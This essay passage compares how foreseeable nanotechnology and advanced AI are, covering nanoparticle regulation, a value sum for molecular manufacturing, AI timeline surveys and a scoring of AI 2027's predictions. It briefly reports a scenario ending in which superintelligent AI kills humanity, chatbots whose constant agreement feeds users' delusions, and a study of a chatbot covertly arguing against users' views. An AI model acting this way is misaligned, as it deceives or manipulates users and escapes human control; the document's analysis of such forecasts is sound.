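Toxicity was a better subject for early study than grey goo because toxicologists could expose cells to sample particles and publish the results before the particles were in wide use. Nobody had, or has, a self-copying machine to examine, so people could argue about the danger but learn very little more about it. By this comparison, Tenner was right to put slow problems ahead of catastrophe, at least for the first quarter-century.

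Regulators also had more trouble with the definition than market analysts did. An analyst can choose and state a definition, but a rule on nanoparticles needs a boundary that both manufacturers and inspectors accept. The International Organization for Standardization issued a definition in 2010, but Roco reported soon afterwards that specialists in environmental and health protection had not fully accepted it. Schummer, in *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology*, describes a related problem for scholars studying the field's effects. The term had no meaningful definition, so researchers in almost every discipline, with little in common, were relabelling their newest work "nano".

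Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired the American government's working group on nanotechnology's environmental and health implications, thinks the process went well on the whole. Writing with Sean Dudley in The Conversation, he recalls protests, opposition from environmental groups and a bombing campaign against researchers. Officials feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, so they brought together scientists, companies, activists and teachers, many of whom knew little about nanotechnology. The results included partnerships, agreed standards and work through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A 2003 law made broad participation part of the government's nanotechnology programme. Maynard and Dudley conclude that developers of a new technology should consult non-experts early and often, because people can understand its implications without understanding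 its details. They think AI policy has relied too heavily on company chiefs and technical experts.

The advice is reasonable, but the nanotechnology case is weaker evidence for it than they suggest. They infer that consultation worked because the technology spread without the feared backlash. But much of the growth was in chips, catalysts and medicines that few buyers thought of as nanotechnology, whereas opponents of genetically modified crops could boycott a visible product, food. Consultation may have helped too, and it probably improved the research on toxicity, but one programme that avoided a backlash isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

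### A sum for molecular manufacturing

Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, ask whether APM, if somebody develops it, would be good or bad for humanity overall. They wanted to inform decisions about whether to fund the research, and so they tried to cover every important sector at once:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

V is the total value of APM to everyone alive now or in the future. Each other letter is the part of that value that comes from one sector, and it can be negative.

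| Term | Sector | Sign and rough size |
|---|---|---|
| G | General material wealth | Positive, modest to moderately large |
| ε | Environment | Positive, very large |
| M | Military affairs | Large benefits and large harms, tentatively positive overall |
| Σ | Surveillance outside the military | Unclear |
| A | Effect on artificial intelligence | Negative, possibly large |
| S | Space travel and colonisation | Positive and quite large, but not urgent |
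| X | Everything else | Unknown |

Umbrello and Baum conclude that the wealth created by atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would probably bring only a moderate benefit, which is surprising because cheap goods are the main thing APM is supposed to provide. They argue that an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, and that the world is already getting richer and will be richer still by the time APM exists. They cite psychological research in which material conditions account for at most about 10% of personal happiness. APM might also put people out of work or strengthen whichever group controlled it, so they think the benefit depends on good government.

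They expect much more for the environment. Cheap solar panels made from common elements could replace fossil fuels. Machines could take carbon dioxide out of the air, which was prohibitively expensive with 2018 technology. Removing it on a large scale would take about 1% of the world's energy use, so cheap solar power would help with this too. APM could also make destructive activities such as strip mining easier, but they think people generally avoid environmental damage when doing so is cheap.

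The military term includes two large, opposing effects. States increasingly want precise weapons with small explosions, and if APM made these cheap, the nuclear powers might be willing to give up some of their warheads. Umbrello and Baum doubt that an arms race is inevitable, because only ten of some 200 states have ever built nuclear weapons and only two ran an open-ended race. But a terrorist group or rogue state could use APM to build a powerful arsenal that was easy to hide. Umbrello and Baum think the two effects might cancel out, but lean towards a net benefit because few groups want to cause destruction on a global scale and better sensors could help find those that do.

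Non-military surveillance has its own term to avoid counting the same benefit twice. Cheap, tiny sensors could help police catch terrorists, governments oppress their citizens, and citizens record police abuses. Which of these would dominate depends on law and on how much one values privacy, so the term is not assigned a positive or negative sign. Space travel would benefit from lighter and cheaper materials, and its very long-term value could be enormous, but a delay of a few decades would do little harm. The term for AI is negative mainly because of the risk that faster computers would speed up its development too much.

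Everything else falls under X, including effects that nobody has thought of. Umbrello and Baum also discuss grey goo here and dismiss it because designers could easily make APM devices that do not produce it, building it deliberately would take great technical skill, and very few people want to destroy all life.

To reach a total, they set aside wealth as smaller, space as less urgent and surveillance as too ambiguous. That leaves two large benefits, for the environment and nuclear disarmament, and two large harms, from rogue actors and AI, which might add up to about zero. They argue that the environmental benefit is probably the largest of the four, because climate change is a well-established danger while the others are more speculative, and because APM would have a fairly small influence on war, terrorism and AI. They conclude that V is probably positive, but that further study could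 easily reverse this.

### What changes the total

Umbrello and Baum give no numbers, which is honest, but some invented ones show how fragile the result is. Suppose the environmental benefit is worth 5 units and each of the other three effects has a size of 3. Then

V = 5 + 3 − 3 − 3 = 2.

The judgement about nuclear weapons could be reversed. Umbrello and Baum mention that cheap precision weapons are more likely to be used. If this led to more wars, including wars between nuclear powers, the +3 would become −3 and the total would fall from 2 to −4. In general, reversing the sign of a term of size t changes the total by 2t, so reversing any benefit larger than half the total makes the total negative. Every benefit in this sum is larger than 1, so reversing any one of them would have this effect.

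The total depends on the size of each term as well as its sign. If the environmental benefit were worth 2 instead of 5, the total would be −1. A smaller benefit is a realistic possibility, because it depends on how much of the problem is left when APM arrives. In 2018 Umbrello and Baum wrote that solar power was still too expensive to compete with fossil fuels in most of the world. Solar panels made in ordinary factories have since become one of the cheapest sources of new electricity. The Rethink Priorities researcher's middle estimate for advanced nanotechnology was 2110, by which time people will have either dealt with most of their emissions or suffered the results. Removing old carbon dioxide from the air might still be very valuable, but APM would probably not be the main solution to climate change.

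Their hope for disarmament also looks doubtful now. They thought Russia, like the United States, was interested in relying less on nuclear weapons, but in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals. Two of the four judgements that decided the total have therefore become doubtful within eight years, though nothing about APM itself has changed. These two judgements depended on forecasts of energy prices and diplomacy.

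Umbrello and Baum admit that their equation leaves out connections between the sectors. This omission matters because space travel is worth nothing to a civilisation that has destroyed itself. If p is the chance of that happening, the space term should be (1 − p)S, and p depends on what happens under M and A. The same correction applies to any benefit that takes a long time to arrive. Without it, the equation doesn't account for the possibility that one very bad outcome cancels all the good ones.

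The terms are also connected because, according to Umbrello and Baum, APM's effects on wealth, weapons and surveillance all depend on how well people govern it. If the terms were independent, an error in one might partly cancel an error in another. But bad governance would probably bring oppression, unemployment and dangerous weapons together, and good governance would avoid most of them. A single figure for V averages these two outcomes, and the difference between them may be far larger than the average.

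Calculating a total also requires treating X as zero. In the same sum for the car in 1908, X would have included smog, so the total would have been wrong however carefully someone had judged the other terms.

The list of effects in the sum is more useful than the total. Readers can use it to see which effects matter most and which disagreements would change the conclusion. It also shows that cheap goods, the most advertised benefit, may not be the most important one.

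### Whether to study what may never exist

Some philosophers think that people should not do this kind of work at all. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a habit of argument that starts with a possible technology and ends with a demand for action now. One of its examples is the argument that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for an age of global abundance and reorganise our economies. The conclusion assumes that the technology is coming, which is only a guess. The argument supports only the much weaker conclusion that if molecular manufacturing arrives, society will face a problem of abundance.

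Nordmann compares this with the statement that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current warming trends continue. That statement has the same form, but people respond by asking whether the trends will continue and what could stop them. He thinks writers on molecular manufacturing skip the corresponding question of whether there is reason to expect the technology. They often confuse what the laws of nature allow with what people can build. Exploratory engineering establishes what the laws of nature allow, but enthusiastic readers take it as evidence of what people can build.

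Nordmann also objects that ethical concern is scarce, and that attention to incredible futures takes it away from present problems. In 2007 he considered nanoparticle toxicity the first genuine ethical problem the field had produced, and it had appeared only after some years of waiting. Grunwald, reviewing the dispute, quotes a later paper in which Nordmann and Arie Rip say that ethicists were discussing devices that read our thoughts and neglecting gradual developments that mattered more.

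Umbrello and Baum rely on two arguments that the philosopher Rebecca Roache made in 2008. The first, which follows from the Collingridge dilemma, is that early study is especially valuable because a technology is easier to steer before institutions and scientists' careers depend on it. The second is that an unlikely outcome deserves attention if the stakes are high enough.

The argument from high stakes works only if the probability is not too small. The Rethink Priorities researcher estimated 5% and the scientist who replied estimated one in ten thousand, though they were answering slightly different questions. If two people disagreed that much about the same danger, the first would give it 500 times as much weight as the second. The dispute between Nordmann and Roache is therefore largely about physics and engineering. Nordmann's demand that people settle the "if" before arguing about the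 "then" seems right here, but it is a reason to study feasibility more, not to ignore the subject.

Umbrello and Baum mostly avoid the fault Nordmann describes. They say throughout that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) may never exist, and they assess its value only on the condition that somebody builds it. There is also little sign that such work drew needed concern away from nanoparticles. Philosophers who stopped writing about molecular manufacturing would not have become toxicologists, and government money for safety went to things that laboratories could test. Speculation may have diverted more concern in public debate, where grey goo made a much better story than the reactivity of small particles.

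Roache's claim about steering is right about particles but unproven for atomically precise manufacturing (APM). Early toxicity research produced findings that remained true as the industry grew, while early estimates of V went out of date. APM is as easy to steer in 2026 as it was in 2008, since nobody has built it. But most of what people need to know to steer it, such as how cheap it would be and who would own it, will become available only as the field grows.

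Nordmann's scepticism about molecular manufacturing has held up well as a forecast. Nineteen years later there is no age of abundance to prepare for, and his dismissal of the 20-to-50-year window still looks right for the early part of that period. But his list of "if and then" arguments also included the idea that criminal law must change if machines act increasingly on their own. By 2026 companies were letting AI agents operate real computer systems with little supervision, and responsibility for the damage they do had become a practical legal question. In 2007 the two possibilities looked about equally remote, and a rule of waiting for genuine problems would have set both aside.

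## Advanced AI, its forecast effects and what has happened so far

In 2026, some well-informed people expect AI to change the economy over several decades, while others expect superintelligence within a few years. They broadly agree on what AI systems can already do, but disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development and how quickly people will reorganise their work to use it.

### A slow forecast and some faster ones

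*AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change. In slides based on it, Narayanan divides the path from a discovery to its effects into stages. Researchers find a method, companies build products on it, people start using the products, and organisations then change how they work. Each stage has its own delays. An AI model that passes the bar exam may be of little use to a law firm, because lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions. Narayanan compares the last stage with the rebuilding of factories around electric motors, and expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

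This forecast assumes that most limits on AI's effects lie outside the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI could not remove these limits by improving its own design, because laws, training and customers' trust would still take time to change. On this view, the pace of AI research matters much less than the pace at which people put AI to use.

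*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster future in a detailed story with specific dates. AI becomes good enough at programming to speed up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by about the end of that year. In one of the two endings, it kills everybody by the middle of 2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, as tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa* recounts. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Their forecast assumes that no shortage of computing power, data or good ideas stops this cycle.

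The philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse rely less on a particular year in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The world's human research workforce grows by a few per cent a year, while the amount of research AI can do is growing many times faster. If AI can stand in for human researchers, total research effort will grow at something like AI's rate. This argument depends on the assumption that thinking is the main thing holding research back.

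Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* takes a middle position, dismissing predictions of massive change in the next few years but making a strong case for it within about fifty. It argues that regulation and the need to retrain people will slow AI for a while, until AI and robots can work where those obstacles do not exist. Its example is a robot colony on the asteroid Ceres, which would need no building permits and displace no workers.

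Narayanan and Kapoor seem most persuasive about hospitals, courts and schools, where many people have to agree to a change. Their argument is weaker for AI research, because AI developers use their own products. By January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project also disputes the slow forecast outside the laboratory. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that safety worries will keep people from using advanced AI for decades. But even forecasters who expect rapid progress accept that a given speedup in coding produces a much smaller speedup in AI research, since experiments also need computing power.

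### What panels of forecasters expect

The largest regular survey of expert opinion gives dates well after 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute also surveyed members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

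The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for advanced AI, under a strict definition. A system on sale to the public must outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the professionals. The median expert expected such a system in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

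Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption the dates are later. The experts gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 if it arrives before 2100, so their overall chance by 2050 is 40% (80% × 50%). On the same condition, they put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065, so their overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. This date is rough, because medians from different questions do not combine exactly.

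The wording of the question also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists, which is a forecast of the panel's opinion as well as of the technology. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had earlier revised a report after the blogger titotal pointed out an error connected with this kind of question.

The institute measured consequences on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, which adds up to a 70% chance of at least matching electricity. Experts had become slightly more confident of large effects since the summer of 2025, and the superforecasters' confidence had risen more.

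These answers are hard to reconcile with the dates for AGI. The experts gave roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 but a 35% chance that AI's effect would be at least as large as agriculture's by 2040. Part of the gap comes from comparing a median with an average, which a few very high answers can raise. The rest implies that some panellists expect transformative AI before advanced AI. Anyone who expects an effect as large as electricity's by 2040 must also think that AI will spread much faster than electric motors did.

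Experts disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. They also found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about superintelligence. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, commissioned a small survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters to find the source of such disagreements. Some people think automating AI research would transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic. The fast forecasts depend on automating AI research, which has no close historical precedent.

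### How well people foresaw what AI could do

Early forecasts of AI were mostly too optimistic about timing. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. In 1965 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky's 1967 forecast was also too optimistic.

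Since about 2024, errors in forecasting AI progress have mostly been underestimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and careers, compared eighteen months of progress with the forecasts of several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd also checked his own five formal forecasts. In two of them, the outcome fell outside his stated range because progress was much faster than he had predicted.

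| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, August 2025: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts, spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
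| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The software test is the exception, and respondents to a separate survey for 2025, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, also overestimated the best score on it. They expected 88% by the end of the year, but the best score was 81% (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

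Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new. He also had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score that has just begun to climb can quickly become a high one.

Forecasts of broad indices have done better. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into its Capabilities Index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) put the current level at 161 and the growth rate at 15 points a year, which implies about 164 or 165 in early November. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2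 had scored 174. If the August figure was right, that was seven or eight months ahead of the trend.

That error is noticeable, but errors in forecasting a single test can be much larger. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports these figures from the foundation. A forecaster who had only the March score could not have known whether a solution was eight months or eight years away.

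An index is smoother because it averages tests at different stages, some nearly solved and some barely begun. M'Hamdi and Jeong found a similar contrast in electronic components, whose progress looks steady over decades but jumps from year to year. But an index is hard to interpret. Someone who had correctly predicted a score of 174 would not have known what an accountant could do with the model, or that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis that month.

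Mathematics was the biggest surprise. According to Todd, more than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. AI solved the one about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted such progress in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his prediction pure fantasy. Todd had expected AI to do much better on hard problems with known answers than on problems that need a new idea, and many experts seem to have made the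 same reasonable guess.

Year-ahead forecasts can also do badly without any such surprise. The State of AI Report, an annual review that publishes its predictions, made 69 forecasts between 2018 and 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The full hits make up 48%, about the same as Kahn and Wiener managed over 33 years. The predictions were presumably meant to be interesting, which excludes most of the safe ones.

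### Scoring *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues filled their scenario with dates and numbers, which makes it unusually easy to check, and they have published two reviews of it. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast events had moved relative to each numerical prediction, and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later note on their review raised this to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues estimated 70 to 90%.

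| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Consumer agents struggle to win wide use in 2025 while coding agents begin to transform programming | Correct |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate reaches $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate reaches $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
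| Leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Nought to two months |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind | About seven months |
| Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026 | Had not happened by August 2026 |
| Leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff by mid-2026 | Not met, in the reviewers' opinion |
| Public attention to AI rises | No rise in the survey they had chosen |

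The last prediction had their largest numerical error. They now think they chose a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year ago. They may be right, but forecasters often blame the measure after a prediction fails. Their predictions were better on technology and money than on governments, competition and public opinion, where their misses were clearest.

The overall pace is less precise than it looks because it depends on choices, all defensible, that the reviewers made while grading their own predictions. In February they preferred to average by category, because seven of their fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The length of software task that AI could complete grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the scenario's pace, depending on which of two curves they used, because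 their original graph contained an error. For the August review they dropped the older benchmark predictions, including the one for the software test, where progress had fallen well short.

Todd independently considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Marcus had called it a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management quoted by tportal, said that AI would need far more practical skill to deal with the real world's complexity, and that society has enormous inertia. Both sides can be right, because the early part of the scenario covers AI companies' abilities and earnings, while its most dramatic claims come later.

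The predicted date for the central claim, that automated coding leads quickly to superintelligence, has not yet arrived. Kokotajlo and colleagues treated 2027 as the most likely year, not as their median estimate. In replies to readers published by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo puts his own median at the time at 2028 and Lifland's in the early 2030s. The dates have since moved both later and earlier. By the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo expected an "automated coder" in late 2029. The term means an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his estimate to mid-2028, and in August he moved it to November 2027. Lifland's August estimate was January 2030, and their colleague Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. Lifland and colleagues report wide uncertainty,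 with Lifland giving a 10% chance that an automated coder will arrive after October 2070.

The simplest of their methods uses a short calculation. Suppose AI makes programmers at AI companies u times as fast, so that the gain is u − 1. If the gain doubles every d months, it reaches the level needed for an automated coder, U − 1, after

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's estimates are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. The gain then has to grow 19-fold, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The starting point is disputed. METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, in a study that it thinks was biased downwards. Starting from 1.04 would add 23 months and move the date to spring 2030. So a 25-fold error in today's gain shifts the date by only about two years, provided the gain keeps doubling at the same rate.

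The argument therefore depends mostly on the doubling time, and the evidence for it is weak. That evidence comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's own staff estimated how much AI helped them. Their estimates rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Lifland and colleagues recognize that employees probably exaggerate, but point out that a constant exaggeration would not change the trend much. However, a speed-up can stall, for instance if dealing with AI's remaining mistakes comes to take up most of the time.

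In August they also said that their dates assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. The condition is clear, but it makes a late arrival harder to count as an error, as with Drexler's date of 2015 for atomically precise manufacturing.

Another forecast of rapid AI progress has a similar record so far. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the essay's main predictions as three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that AI models anyone can download would fade away. Like the misses in *AI 2027*, it concerned how companies and countries would behave.

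### Expected effects and measured ones

The number of people using AI has grown very quickly, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. At first, people used AI little at work. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Todd says people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with the 4% most forecasters had expected.

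Narayanan puts the gain in labour productivity from AI at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more. If that holds for 5.7% of work, a rough estimate of the total gain is 1.4 points, or less than half a point a year over the three years since ChatGPT appeared.

A gain of that size could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and does not resemble the surges of the 1920s or late 1990s.

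Most people forecast this correctly. At the end of 2025, Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) predicted rapid improvement in AI and only modest effects on the economy. Todd had expected most of the economy to carry on much as before. The result does little to settle the dispute between people who forecast slow change and those who forecast fast change, because neither side expected a large rise in productivity by now. In the fast scenarios, the economy changes only after AI has taken over AI research.

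Spending on AI already affects growth. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and Axios reported that the government had revised the figure upwards partly because of investment in AI infrastructure. But a new data centre counts towards output as soon as it is built, even if nobody has found a productive use for it. Growth from this spending reflects an expectation that AI will be useful, rather than the effects of using it.

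Individual companies' results are also easy to misread because customers who use an AI tool may differ from those who don't. Observer reports that OpenAI's shopping agent did poorly in a trial with Walmart, whereas about half the users of Walmart's app have tried its own chatbot, and their average orders are 35% larger than other customers'. Observer takes this as a sign that agents succeed when companies put them into services people already trust. That may be so, but people who were already planning a large order may also be more likely to consult a chatbot.

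Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that speeding up the early stages of research moves the bottleneck to later ones, such as testing and checking. A longer backlog isn't necessarily bad, because a scientist with more ideas can choose better ones to test. But the growth in backlogs is evidence against the assumption that thinking is the main constraint on research, at least where research requires experiments.

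Narayanan's account of delays at every stage predicts this kind of result, so it counts as a forecast effect, although nobody forecast its size. The hours saved are less certain because they are scientists' own estimates. In a METR trial of early-2025 AI tools, programmers took longer when they could use the tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

Early evidence suggests that open argument by AI deserves more attention than the hidden influence on users' opinions that was a common worry. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden influence on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Opinion moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.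 The experiment covered one policy over two months, so it does not rule out larger effects over many years or on subjects that people care less about.

The forecast that AI would manipulate elections looked wrong in September 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor listed it among the predicted harms that had not appeared. That is less clear now. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports that spending before the November 2026 American elections was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Some of the advertisements only used AI in place of stock footage, but others were fabricated videos of opponents. The forecasters were right that campaigns would use AI, but perhaps two years early. The spending figures don't show whether the advertisements changed votes.

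Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of an unforeseen effect is the AI companion. They say that the number of people who form attachments to chatbots surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot's constant agreement seems to feed a user's delusions. According to one reader's list of its predictions, *AI 2027* did expect such attachments, with 10% of Americans regarding an AI as a close friend. But Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it in 2025, when companion apps already had many users.

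Kokotajlo's earlier essay, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), forecast the next five years of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate. They say his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he conceded this. So the same person, writing about the same technology at the same time, did much worse on consequences than on feasibility and timing. Wise and Arb Research found the same difference among earlier forecasters.

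Narayanan and Kapoor draw the strongest conclusion from such cases, that nobody can tell what the social effects of AI will be in three to five years, even if AI stops improving. This goes a little too far. People did foresee slow growth in productivity, shifting bottlenecks in research and weak demand for shopping agents, all of which follow from how organisations and customers usually behave. The surprises came from new relationships between people and chatbots, with which there was much less experience.

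The effect of AI on jobs is still uncertain. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the work within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect demand for radiologists to grow for decades, for reasons other than any particular ability in which radiologists outperform AI. Hinton treated the job as a set of tasks that a machine either could or could not do, and left out whatever else keeps hospitals hiring doctors. But the fact that hospitals have kept their radiologists for ten years is weak evidence about the effects of AI that can do most desk work at once, which nobody has yet observed.

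Forecasts about personal life will take even longer to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, about two-thirds of experts and of the public, and about half of the superforecasters, expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years. Few people would have thought to ask this question before chatbots became popular, and there is no agreed measure for scoring the answers in 2046.

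## Whether AI or nanotechnology is harder to foresee

In the early 2000s, writers who worried about both AI and nanotechnology tended to give nanotechnology priority. "Nanotechnology" in these comparisons nearly always means atomically precise manufacturing (APM). Drexler, who has done more than anyone to promote APM, now gives AI priority. These rankings don't show which is harder to foresee, because a technology can matter enormously and still be fairly predictable.

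### How far each might reach

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, grouped intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because each could produce things that copy themselves, which a bomb cannot do. He also thought small groups could build such things with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required scarce materials and closely guarded information.

Joy gave dates but did not rank the three. He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 and the breakthrough that would lead to assemblers was quite likely by about 2020. Physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, but he changed his mind in 1999, when one of them told him that electronic circuits made from individual molecules had become practical. He expected these circuits to attract investment into nanotechnology and keep computers improving for another thirty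 years, so both dates depended on the same news. Computers kept improving, but with silicon chips, and assemblers had not been built by the end of 2020.

Bostrom's 2002 list of ways in which humanity might suddenly die out, in rough order of likelihood, begins with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. Nuclear war is second, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we live is third, a badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, and an accident with nanotechnology is sixth. He offered this order as a basis for discussion. He thought a destructive self-replicating machine would be much easier to build than a defence against it, and hard to regulate because its makers would need no rare isotopes or conspicuous factories.

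For the *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008 to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives some of the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
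| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat its results with caution. For instance, they left out blank answers, although some participants may have meant them as zero. Participants gave AI and nanotechnology weapons the same chance of killing everyone, but thought the weapons more likely to kill a million or a billion people. For AI, the median chance of extinction equaled the median chance of a billion deaths. This suggests they expected an AI disaster of that size to kill everyone, though medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

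These percentages also depend on whether and when participants expected each technology to exist. Nanotechnology weapons cannot kill a million people unless somebody builds them, so a 25% chance of those deaths requires at least a 25% chance that the weapons exist before 2100. In 2022, the Rethink Priorities researcher estimated a 20 to 70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible and, if it is, an even chance that it arrives by 2110. Together, these estimates give a 10 to 35% chance that it arrives by 2110. Even at 35%, the technology would have to lead to a million deaths about 70% of the time to produce the 25% figure. The 2008 participants must have been far more confident that it was coming, so their high ranking of nanotechnology was partly a judgement about feasibility and timing.

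Drexler's present ranking is the most surprising, given his career in nanotechnology. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary." He gives most weight to people's general ability to design, build and run complicated systems on a large scale. AI raises that ability whatever machines people use, and he thinks that better robots and automated research would have broadly the same implications as atomically precise manufacturing (APM). He also expects AI to set the pace of progress toward APM, because design is the slow step.

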